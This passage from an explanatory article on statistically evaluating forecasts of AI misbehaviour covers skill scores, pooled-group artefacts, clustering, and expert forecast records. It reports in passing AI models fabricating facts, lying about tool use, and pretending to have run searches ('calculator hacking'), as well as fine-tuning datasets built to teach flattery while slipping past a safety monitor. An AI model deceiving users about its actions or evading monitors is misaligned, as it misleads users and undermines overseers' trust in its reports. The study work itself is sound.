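| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer in the first three rows, and the previous rate was closer in the last three. Excluding fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, while excluding lying about tools would have left it with a much worse average than the previous rate.

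The p-values also changed as the study went on:

| Stage | Against the previous rate | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes, both in the reference forecasts. One was an error in calculating the challenging-prompts estimates. The other was a copying error that put the previous rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which turned a strong reference forecast into a poor one. Williams and colleagues say that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes. A mistake in a reference forecast is easy to overlook because developers have less reason to check a forecast they hope to beat.

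Other simple references would have done worse than the previous rate. The average over the three earlier models was closer than the previous rate to GPT-5.4's actual rate in only two of the nine categories of forbidden content. Extrapolating the trend would have predicted the direction of change correctly in only 7 of the 18 cases where two earlier rates were available, while the simulation was right in 13. Many rates rose with one model and fell with the next, and extrapolating a change that then reverses gives a larger error than assuming no change.

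### Categories that changed and categories that did not

The simulation was a more accurate forecast than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute the cases where it was less accurate to a persistent bias in the simulation, which mattered most where rates barely changed.

That explanation is plausible, but the split favours the simulation. A category counts as changed when the new rate is far from the old one, which means the persistence forecast was badly wrong. Any competent tool should be more accurate than persistence in most of those categories. Developers also can't use the split before release, because they don't yet know which rates will change. They do know where the simulation predicts a change. Its forecast differed from the previous rate by a factor of at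 least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was more accurate than the previous rate in four of them. On this evidence, large predicted changes were no more trustworthy than small ones.

### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations are the same, so any gap between the rate in the replay and the real rate must come from the simulated environment. The gap between the replay and the original forecast comes from the change in what users were asking.

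The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the version that serves real users. The fix did not immediately improve the track record, because when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out in July, the simulation had changed too much for the company to fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5.

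Misbehaviour rates also changed while a single model was in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks of one deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. "The last observed value" therefore depends on which weeks are sampled. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the measurements of GPT-5.4 began, and a rate from early March might have been harder to beat.

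### The correlation of 0.91

Across 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates from three deployments, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence for the simulation than it appears, because some behaviours are much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in a test. Any forecast that ranks common behaviours above rare ones, including a forecast that nothing will change, will correlate well with the outcomes.

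In the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, and the previous rates have a correlation of 0.87. Correlation ignores uniform errors, so forecasts that were all ten times too high would score as well as accurate ones.

Correlating the predicted change in each category with the actual change is a more informative test, because it removes the differences in frequency between categories. The correlation is about 0.4, or about 0.7 if calculator hacking is excluded. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the predicted and actual changes are measured from the same previous rate, so any error in that rate shifts them in the same direction. They still suggest that the simulation predicts some real changes.

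If so, combining it with persistence should help. Averaging the two forecasts in each category would have beaten both. The gap between the average's score and that of a forecaster who knew the actual rates would have been about 28% smaller than the gap for the previous rate, and almost 50% smaller than the gap for the simulation. This is an after-the-fact calculation on 20 categories, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But it shows how a tool that only ties with a reference can still be useful, since the two may be wrong about different things.

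OpenAI has since moved towards a different kind of combination. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5 so that biases common to both would cancel. Multiplying the previous model's real rate by the simulated change turns this comparison into a forecast. In the nine categories of forbidden content for GPT-5.4, this method would have roughly halved the previous rate's shortfall.

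OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also compares results from simulations. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. This amounts to a forecast that serious misbehaviour will fall by about half, which can be given a skill score only after someone compares it with real use.

### Why one reference is not enough

A persistence forecast predicts that the next model will be the same as the last, so its error equals the change between them. If nothing changes, the forecast is perfect and no tool can have positive skill against it. If a danger grows tenfold, the forecast is too low by a factor of ten. It can also never warn of something new, because it predicts that each model will stay below a dangerous threshold if the last one did. That prediction is right every time until the first model crosses the threshold.

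The better forecast for calculator hacking changed as the behaviour became familiar. When it was new, a persistence forecast, which repeats the previous rate, would have put it at zero, whereas an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. By GPT-5.4 the behaviour was familiar, and the simulation predicted that it would almost disappear. The persistence forecast was much more accurate, though it was too low by a factor of three.

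The choice of reference also depends on the decision. A developer considering replacing an existing test needs a comparison with that test, and the simulation did well in that comparison. A developer who could reuse the last model's figures needs a comparison with persistence across all categories, including those whose rates did not change. OpenAI's public announcement reported a median error of a factor of 1.5 and compared the simulation with the previous rate only where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, using the previous rate as the forecast also gave a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

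## Apparent skill from mixing groups with different base rates

The choice of group matters even more when someone *pools* questions about common and rare failures, meaning they score them together. A forecaster who knows only which failure each question is about will then appear skilful, even if they don't know which datasets cause that failure.

### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, studied this effect after Hamill published a surprisingly good score for wind forecasts five days ahead. They imagined a planet with two small islands, one warmer than the other, where nobody can predict the weather from one day to the next. Each day, the forecasters on each island draw 100 random temperatures from that island's long-run distribution. The share above zero is their probability that the day's maximum will be above zero. These forecasts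 don't depend on that day's actual weather, so their skill should be zero.

Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored the two islands together. Skill was positive, and it rose as the islands' average temperatures moved apart. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, for example, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the pooled Brier skill is about 46%. The usual calculation compares every forecast with the pooled base rate of 50%, which is wrong for both islands, so anyone who knows which island they are on can beat it.

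Pooling also raised the score of realistic forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 millimetres of rain or snow would fall in a day at locations across the mainland United States. They used the equitable threat score, on which random yes-or-no forecasts get 0 and perfect ones get 1. With all locations pooled, the score was about 0.415. When they sorted locations into six groups by how often they had days this wet, and averaged the groups' scores, the result was about 0.28. Forecasts were better in wet places, which counted for more in the pooled score.

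The conference paper *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics* describes the effect as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups.

### A worked example with two kinds of failure

Suppose a developer has 200 questions about whether a fine-tuning run will cause a failure. Half concern a rare failure that appears in 5% of runs, and half concern a common one that appears in 50%. A forecaster who has read none of the fine-tuning datasets answers "5%" to every question about the rare failure and "50%" to every question about the common one.

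| | Rare failure | Common failure | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Cases with the failure | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Base rate | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.0475 | 0.2500 | 0.1994 |
| Brier score of the forecaster | 0.0475 | 0.2500 | 0.1488 |
| Brier skill | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Within each group, the forecaster has zero skill, because every forecast equals that group's base rate. Pooling the groups changes the reference forecast to 27.5%, which is too high for one group and too low for the other, so the forecaster's skill rises to 1 − 0.1488 / 0.1994, or 25%. The tool in the earlier example with 100 datasets had a skill of only 9.4%, even though it could tell riskier datasets from safer ones.

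The AUROC rises because most of its comparisons are between cases from different groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on bias in medical prediction, writes the overall AUROC as a weighted sum of comparisons within groups and across them. Here there are 55 × 145 = 7,975 pairs of one case with the failure and one without:

| Case with the failure | Case without it | Pairs | Score per pair |
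|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | Rare group | 4,750 | 1 |
| Rare group | Common group | 250 | 0 |
| Same group as the other case | Same group as the other case | 2,975 | 0.5 (tie) |

The AUROC is (4,750 + 1,487.5) / 7,975 = 0.78. It is above 0.5 only because of the first row, where correct ranking requires knowing only that one failure is more common than the other.

Pooling groups can also hide how well a score ranks cases within each group. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that ranks cases perfectly inside every group but orders the groups in a way unrelated to risk. With 16 groups of equal size, each with a base rate of 50%, its pooled AUROC would be 0.53.

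### A probe that detected hard problems

Several studies have trained *probes*, simple models that read a language model's internal state, to predict early in an attempt whether the model will solve the problem. The published AUROCs range from 0.79 to 0.95. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reconstructed one such probe, which reads the internal state after four tokens (words or parts of words), and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849.

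The data contained 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, so Bulut could also compare attempts at the same problem. On the 22 problems with enough variation in outcomes, the average AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. The probe had mostly detected which problems were hard. A further search found some information about individual attempts, but it was small on average and concentrated in three problems.

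Many studies use one attempt per problem. The pooled AUROC then compares only attempts at different problems, so it can't show whether a probe has learned anything about the attempt itself. In a separate collection of 192,315 attempts by the model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each outcome from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, within the published range for probes, even though this method uses no information from the attempt it is predicting.

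### How AlignmentForecastBench works

AlignmentForecastBench, Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning benchmark, has the same problem because some of its 16 kinds of failure appear much more often than others.

Chen and colleagues wrote ten of the 32 datasets, each to teach one failure in one field, such as flattery in business advice, and kept only examples that an AI safety monitor would not flag. Six more contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of training conversations, and they mixed flawed examples into ten of those 16, in proportions from 10% to 50%.

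Each of the 200 multiple-choice questions used to measure a failure has one bad option, and the researchers sampled 20 answers to every question before and after fine-tuning. They counted the failure as having appeared only if the results met two conditions:

- The share of bad answers rose consistently across the 200 questions, according to a paired statistical test with *p* < 0.05.
- The average rise was larger than the changes that harmless fine-tuning usually causes in the same model. The researchers measured these changes on the six harmless datasets and set each model's threshold so that at most about 5% of harmless runs would cross it.

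The second condition is necessary because the statistical test, with 200 paired questions, can detect a rise of half a percentage point, which is too small to matter in practice. Only the harmless health dataset was used both to set the thresholds and to test the forecasts. Recalculating the thresholds without it changed 8 of the 426 test outcomes and barely affected the results.

To test their tool, Chen and colleagues held out nine datasets and the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fitted the tool on the 12 weaker models and other datasets, so every test case combined a new model with new data. They ran 27 of the 45 possible combinations of held-out model and dataset, and checked each for 15 or 16 kinds of failure. This gave 426 cases, 95 of them positive.

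The models being fine-tuned had an AUROC of 0.448 when predicting their own changes, below the 0.48 to 0.65 of leading models that answered directly. Three leading models improved from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when the researchers showed them how the same dataset had changed weaker models. An open model fine-tuned for the forecasting task reached 0.682.

### Results with and without pooling

A forecast based only on how often each kind of failure had appeared in earlier runs scored 0.713, better than any leading model that answered directly, even though this forecast is the same for every dataset.

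| Forecast based on | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a kind of failure | AUROC within a dataset | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure's past frequency | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 | 0.153 |
| Past frequency and the model's rate before fine-tuning | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.148 |
| Both of these and a rating of the dataset | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.133 |

The last row shows a simplified version of the tool, which uses one rating of the dataset instead of two and performs about as well as the full version. Its AUROC is 0.80 whether or not the calculation mixes kinds of failure, so differences between kinds of failure do not explain its ability to rank cases.

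The pooled AUROC could not have shown this, because with 16 kinds of failure, at most about 6% of the pairs used to calculate it compare two cases of the same kind. If the tool had been guessing within each kind, its pooled AUROC would have dropped only from about 0.80 to 0.78.

The effect of pooling is larger for Brier skill. Chen and colleagues publish Brier scores without converting them to skill, but the conversion is simple:

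| Reference forecast | Reference's Brier score | Skill of the tool (0.133) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every case | 0.250 | 47% |
| Base rate of the test cases (95 of 426) | 0.173 | 23% |
| Past frequency of each kind of failure | 0.153 | 13% |

The 13% best measures what the tool adds for someone who already has a table of past frequencies. About half of the tool's improvement over the test base rate comes from knowing which failures are common. The 23% is also useful for comparing the tool with alternatives, some of which did poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the full tool's four features, had a Brier score of 0.206, which is a skill of −19% against the same base rate.

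Even the results for a single kind of failure mix different groups. The nine test datasets include two that the researchers wrote to teach a failure and one that contains only harmless health questions. A tool could get some of its 0.80 score by separating obviously flawed data from clean data, which is easier than judging datasets that all look acceptable.

### Why the effect of a model's starting rate reverses

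The second row of the AUROC table adds the model's *starting rate*, the share of bad answers it gave before fine-tuning. With all kinds of failure pooled, higher starting rates go with more failures after fine-tuning. Within a single kind of failure, however, the models that developed the failure had usually started with slightly lower rates.

The positive relationship comes from differences between failures. Some failures are both more common before fine-tuning and easier to induce with it, so they have high starting rates and high base rates. Once a forecast includes each failure's past frequency, the starting rate can improve the forecast only by explaining differences between models.

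Chen and colleagues attribute the negative relationship largely to how they define the outcome. They measure the rise from the starting rate, so a model that starts higher rises less to reach the same final rate. Suppose fine-tuning brings two models to 6% bad answers, one from 3% and the other from 5%. If the threshold is a rise of two percentage points, only the first model counts as having developed the failure, although both now give bad answers at the same rate.

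*The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that a change is always correlated with its starting value, usually negatively. If the scores before and after have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, the correlation between the starting score and the change is −√((1 − *r*)/2), which is −0.5 when *r* is 0.5.

Measurement error adds to the effect, because a starting rate measured too high by chance makes the measured rise too small. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that patients with the highest initial pressure benefited most, but the pattern disappeared under more appropriate analysis. Random error probably matters less in AlignmentForecastBench, where each starting rate comes from 4,000 answers.

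This affects how much credit the tool should get for reading the data. In Chen and colleagues' own results, past frequency and the starting rate together reach 0.700 without any reading of the dataset, which contradicts their claim that all the discrimination within a kind of failure comes from reading it. The starting rate can help predict which models will show a measured rise. But for a given model and kind of failure, it is the same whatever the dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between datasets for one model, and the claim is correct for that choice.

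### Scoring each group separately

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately when there are enough cases. If the analyst needs a single figure, they can use each group's own base rate as its reference. In the example with two kinds of failure, this lowers the reference's pooled Brier score from 0.1994 to 0.1488, and the forecaster's skill falls from 25% to zero. To measure discrimination, the analyst can calculate the AUROC within each group and average the results.

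Groups still have unequal influence on a combined skill score. *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, by Richling, Grieger and Rust, shows that each group contributes its own skill multiplied by its share of the cases and by the ratio of the reference's error in that group to the reference's average error overall. In the same example, the rare failure has half the cases but only 16% of the weight, because predicting the base rate already gives a small Brier score when failures are rare. A tool with 40% skill on the rare failure and none on the common one would have a combined skill of about 6%, compared with 20% for a simple average of the two groups' skills.

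If the rare failure is the dangerous one, the 6% hides the skill score that matters most to a developer. The simple average avoids this, but it brings back the incentive to hedge when groups are small. Publishing each group's skill score and number of cases is safer.

An average AUROC across groups also depends on how the groups are weighted. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, tested a model that predicted deaths after brain injury among 2,081 patients in 35 European hospitals. The average AUROC within hospitals was 0.75 when every hospital counted equally, and 0.84 when hospitals with more precise estimates counted for more. They recommend a method that allows for real differences between hospitals. With this method, the average was 0.77, and the AUROC in a new hospital would probably lie between 0.60 and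 0.95.

Small groups make the reference unreliable as well. AlignmentForecastBench has about 27 test cases for each kind of failure, and on average only six of them are positive. If an analyst calculated each failure's base rate from those same cases, the reference would fit them too closely. Even if the past frequencies were exactly right, this would lower the tool's skill score from 13% to about 10%. Hamill and Juras therefore prefer base rates from independent data, which the past frequencies in AlignmentForecastBench provide.

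They also suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common in every group. On the islands, the event could be a temperature above the island's median. For fine-tuning, it could be a dataset increasing a given failure more than the median dataset does. But this changes what is being predicted, because a dataset can be worse than the median without being dangerous.

Hamill and Juras also suggest an easy check. Before scoring a tool, the analyst can score the groups' base rates as though they were the tool's forecasts. If the result is above zero, the scoring method gives credit just for knowing those rates. The groups could be kinds of failure, models, datasets or release dates.

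### When knowing the group is enough

Knowing which groups are risky can still be valuable. Bulut points out that a signal of problem difficulty is useful for deciding how to handle each problem, even if it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. A developer with a limited testing budget, choosing among all combinations of dataset and failure, should also want to know which failures are common. Removing the differences between groups would discard that information.

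Movahhedrad and colleagues say the right measure depends on how people will use the ranking. If people will compare cases only within each group, the AUROC within groups is appropriate. If one list will rank cases from every group, the pooled AUROC is appropriate, but only for the mix of groups in the test. The researchers compared 35 methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty on four sets of questions. In 66 comparisons, one method beat another on all four sets but lost on some mixture of them.

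For AlignmentForecastBench, the best measure depends on what the developer has already decided. A developer who is worried about deception and has several datasets to choose from needs to read them, because past frequency predicts no better than chance (AUROC 0.500). If the developer has already chosen a dataset and must decide which failures to test for afterwards, past frequency alone has an AUROC of 0.824. Adding the model's starting rate raises this to 0.841, and reading the dataset as well raises it only to 0.842.

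## How many cases it takes to show a small gain

AlignmentForecastBench has only about six positive test cases for each kind of failure, and the invented example has 100 cases. With so few cases, a useless tool can score better than the reference forecast by luck. An analyst can check for this by comparing the gain with how much it would vary from one set of cases to the next.

### Testing a gain case by case

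For each case, the analyst subtracts the tool's squared error from the reference forecast's. In the 100-case example, where the reference is 20% for every dataset, the difference can take four values:

| Tool's forecast | Outcome | Cases | Reference's error minus tool's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Failure | 14 | 0.64 − 0.4225 = 0.2175 |
| 35% | No failure | 26 | 0.04 − 0.1225 = −0.0825 |
| 10% | Failure | 6 | 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17 |
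| 10% | No failure | 54 | 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 |

The gain in Brier score is the mean difference, 0.015. A gain this small can still matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that language models improved by the same amount in a year on general questions about world events.

The standard deviation of the differences is about 0.10, nearly seven times their mean. Dividing it by the square root of the number of cases gives the *standard error*, about 0.010. This is the typical distance between the measured gain and the gain the tool would have over a very long run of similar cases. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, from −0.005 to 0.035. As a skill score, that is −3% to 22%, so the tool's measured skill of 9.4% is compatible with no skill.

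By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain with a test at the 5% level. The number of cases this takes is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gain)²

The measured gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true gain were exactly that large, the measured gain would fall short half the time. If the true gain were 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of detecting it would rise from 50% to 80%. For the invented tool, the formula gives about 360 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With 100 cases, the chance is about 31%.

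The requirement changes quickly with the quality of the tool. The table assumes calibrated forecasts for the same two groups of datasets.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Skill | Gain in Brier score | Standard deviation | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% and 15% | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.05 | 1,430 |
| 35% and 10% | 9.4% | 0.015 | 0.10 | 360 |
| 50% and 0% | 37.5% | 0.060 | 0.19 | 80 |

When the tool separates the groups half as well, the gain falls to a quarter of its size but the standard deviation only halves, so the test needs four times as many cases to show the gain.

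The analyst has to subtract one forecast's score from the other's case by case. Both forecasts have large errors when a failure occurs, and subtracting removes this shared variation. Treating the two Brier scores as results from unrelated sets of cases would triple the standard error and raise the number of cases needed to about 3,700. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same method for comparing two language models on the same questions.

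The formula also relies on the mean following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), cited in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), advise against using this approximation in language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Forecasts about new frontier models produce cases far more slowly than this. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT study covered four models in about seven months. In 2025, OpenAI's models crossed three of the risk thresholds that a large forecasting survey had asked about. At three cases a year, collecting 360 would take 120 years. Even if five companies each supplied four independent questions a year, it would take 18 years.

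### Cases that share a dataset or a model

Researchers can get more cases by asking many questions about each model and dataset. Chen and colleagues got 426 cases this way, but from only nine datasets and five models. If the AI auditor misjudges a dataset, the mistake affects the forecasts for every model and every kind of failure tested with that dataset. Related cases like these form a *cluster*, and each additional case in a cluster adds less information than an independent one.

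For clusters of equal size, the effective number of cases is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between two cases in the same cluster. With nine datasets, *m* is about 47. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 426 cases carry as much information as 76 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores clustering is too small by a factor of 2.4. The 0.1 is an assumption. With a correlation of 0.02 the effective number would be about 220, and with 0.3 it would be about 29.

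Adding more cases from the same datasets hardly helps. If Chen and colleagues had tested all 45 combinations of model and dataset for all 16 failures, they would have had 720 cases, but the effective number of cases would have risen only from 76 to 81. Adding more models and failures could never have raised it past 90. Spreading the original 426 cases evenly over 32 datasets would have raised it to about 190.

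The nine datasets aren't fully independent either. Six are versions of UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, with varying amounts of flattery mixed in, including none. If those six count as one source, there are four sources, and with the same assumed correlation the effective number is below 40.

The tool's Brier score was 0.133, which is 0.020 better than the 0.153 from using each failure's past frequency as the forecast. If the difference in scores varies from case to case as much as in the invented example, that gain is about four standard errors with 426 independent cases but only 1.7 with 76. The tool may well predict better than a table of past frequencies, but nine datasets are too few to establish that firmly.

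Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.801, with a one-standard-error range of 0.774 to 0.827 that they calculated by resampling the 426 cases as if they were independent. When they repeated the procedure with 200 random choices of which models and datasets to hold out, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. They attribute this wider range to differences between combinations of model and dataset, not to noise in the forecaster. But for a developer with one new model and one new dataset, those differences are part of the uncertainty.

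Allowing for clustering by dataset also changes which features appear to matter. The model's starting rate was a significant predictor in an ordinary test, with a p-value of 0.003, but allowing for clustering raised this to 0.086. The failure's past frequency and the rating of how broadly a dataset pushes towards misbehaviour remained highly significant.

The correction can be large even with thousands of questions. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that uses decades-old methods to calculate clustered standard errors and case-by-case comparisons for language-model tests.

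An AI grader can introduce an error that all the cases share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied the effects of the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. In its applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones. Adding more cases with the same grader narrows the ordinary confidence interval but doesn't remove the shared error, so the figure at the interval's center may still be wrong.

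### Reporting the best of many tools

A tool with no true gain has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than the reference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. If a developer tries 20 such tools and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. With 100 cases and the same standard error as before, the best of these 20 tools with no true gain would show an average gain of about 0.019, which is more than the invented tool's 0.015.

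The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tools, each would have to pass at the 0.25% level, and detecting the invented tool's gain would take about 690 cases. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test of forecasts about subjects such as elections, prices and protests. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether each of 527 forecasters did better than that price. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

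Two forecasters were significantly better before the correction: a system from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the median of a group of superforecasters (p = 0.017), people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That argument works better for the superforecasters, who were part of the benchmark from the start. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system for its high rank on the same leaderboard, which may have been partly due to luck on those questions.

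Preregistering the test before anyone sees the outcomes prevents this kind of selection. The developer records which tool, cases, score and reference forecast will count, and how many comparisons there will be. Readers can then distinguish the planned test from the best of 20 attempts. But preregistration can't make related cases independent or raise the number of cases from 76 to 360. It also can't help if people can't agree on what happened, which has been a problem in forecasting AI risk.

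### What forecasters expected in 2025

Experts can make forecasts in place of automated tools, but few forecasting questions about dangerous capabilities have been resolved. One of the best records comes from a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for five benchmarks with the best scores at the end of 2025.

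| Benchmark | Score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 points. A persistence forecast based on the scores in the table would have missed by 40. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, and a persistence forecast updated with its reported scores on two of the benchmarks would have missed by 30. The forecasters beat persistence either way, but this comparison doesn't show whether they would have beaten an extrapolated trend.

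The forecasters' largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Some had not extrapolated its trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for hacking. The organisers later learned that the starting figure was also out of date, because a US government institute had already measured 45% (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

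These five results are also a cluster, because the same new models produced most of the progress on all five benchmarks. Surveying more people doesn't solve this. Forecasters could give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and on average about 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks did. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because all 149 ranges for RE-Bench, for example, were tested against a single result.

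The survey also asked whether OpenAI's ratings of its models' risk would rise by the end of 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattack, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped that category.

The Brier score for the three forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. But that result depends on one disputed outcome. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues said in May that the weapons question would therefore have no clear answer. Epoch AI later counted it as "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition. Without that question, the Brier score is 0.141, and skill against a constant 50% forecast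 rises from −3% to about 44%. Skill against the base rate of the same cases can't be calculated, because every event happened and forecasting the base rate of 100% would have had no error.

### Biology forecasts that missed in opposite directions

Experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people in each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

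| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about five people succeeded without AI and about four with it, so the observed rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 2% to 15% without AI and from 1% to 13% with it. The median forecast of 12% without AI is within its interval, so chance could explain that error, but the forecast of 27% with AI is far above its interval. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial detected no benefit.

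Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but no difference between groups was statistically significant. All 77 people also predicted the same trial. Parry and colleagues say one noisy result isn't enough to tell whether forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge.

Experts made the opposite mistake about the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of how to fix problems with complex laboratory procedures. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on this test in 2030 or later, but it did so in early 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* gives a score of 43.8% for OpenAI's o3, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

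The gap between answering questions about laboratory work and doing it can explain both errors. The experts underestimated how soon models would have the knowledge and overestimated how much it would help a novice in mid-2025. A developer who raised every biology forecast because of the virology test would have made the forecast for the laboratory trial less accurate.

### Do forecasters usually expect too little?

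In most of the wider record, progress came faster than forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

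The institute's 2022 tournament had a similar result. Its experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the progress that later occurred on three benchmarks. If these are the probabilities they gave to progress at least that fast, well-calibrated forecasters' values would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Three independent values would all fall below 50% one time in eight, so this result alone is weak evidence.

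According to Astral Codex Ten, some forecasting experts think the misses may be one large correlated failure. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who is wrong about the general pace will be wrong about dozens of questions at once. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI. The correlated-failure explanation is a good reason not to count each miss separately. But forecasts made in 2022, 2024 and 2025 were all too low on mathematics, and the later forecasters could have learned from the earlier misses, so a real tendency to underestimate benchmark progress is more likely than a single stroke of bad luck. There is much less evidence that forecasters underestimate practical abilities, and the laboratory trial contradicts that evidence.

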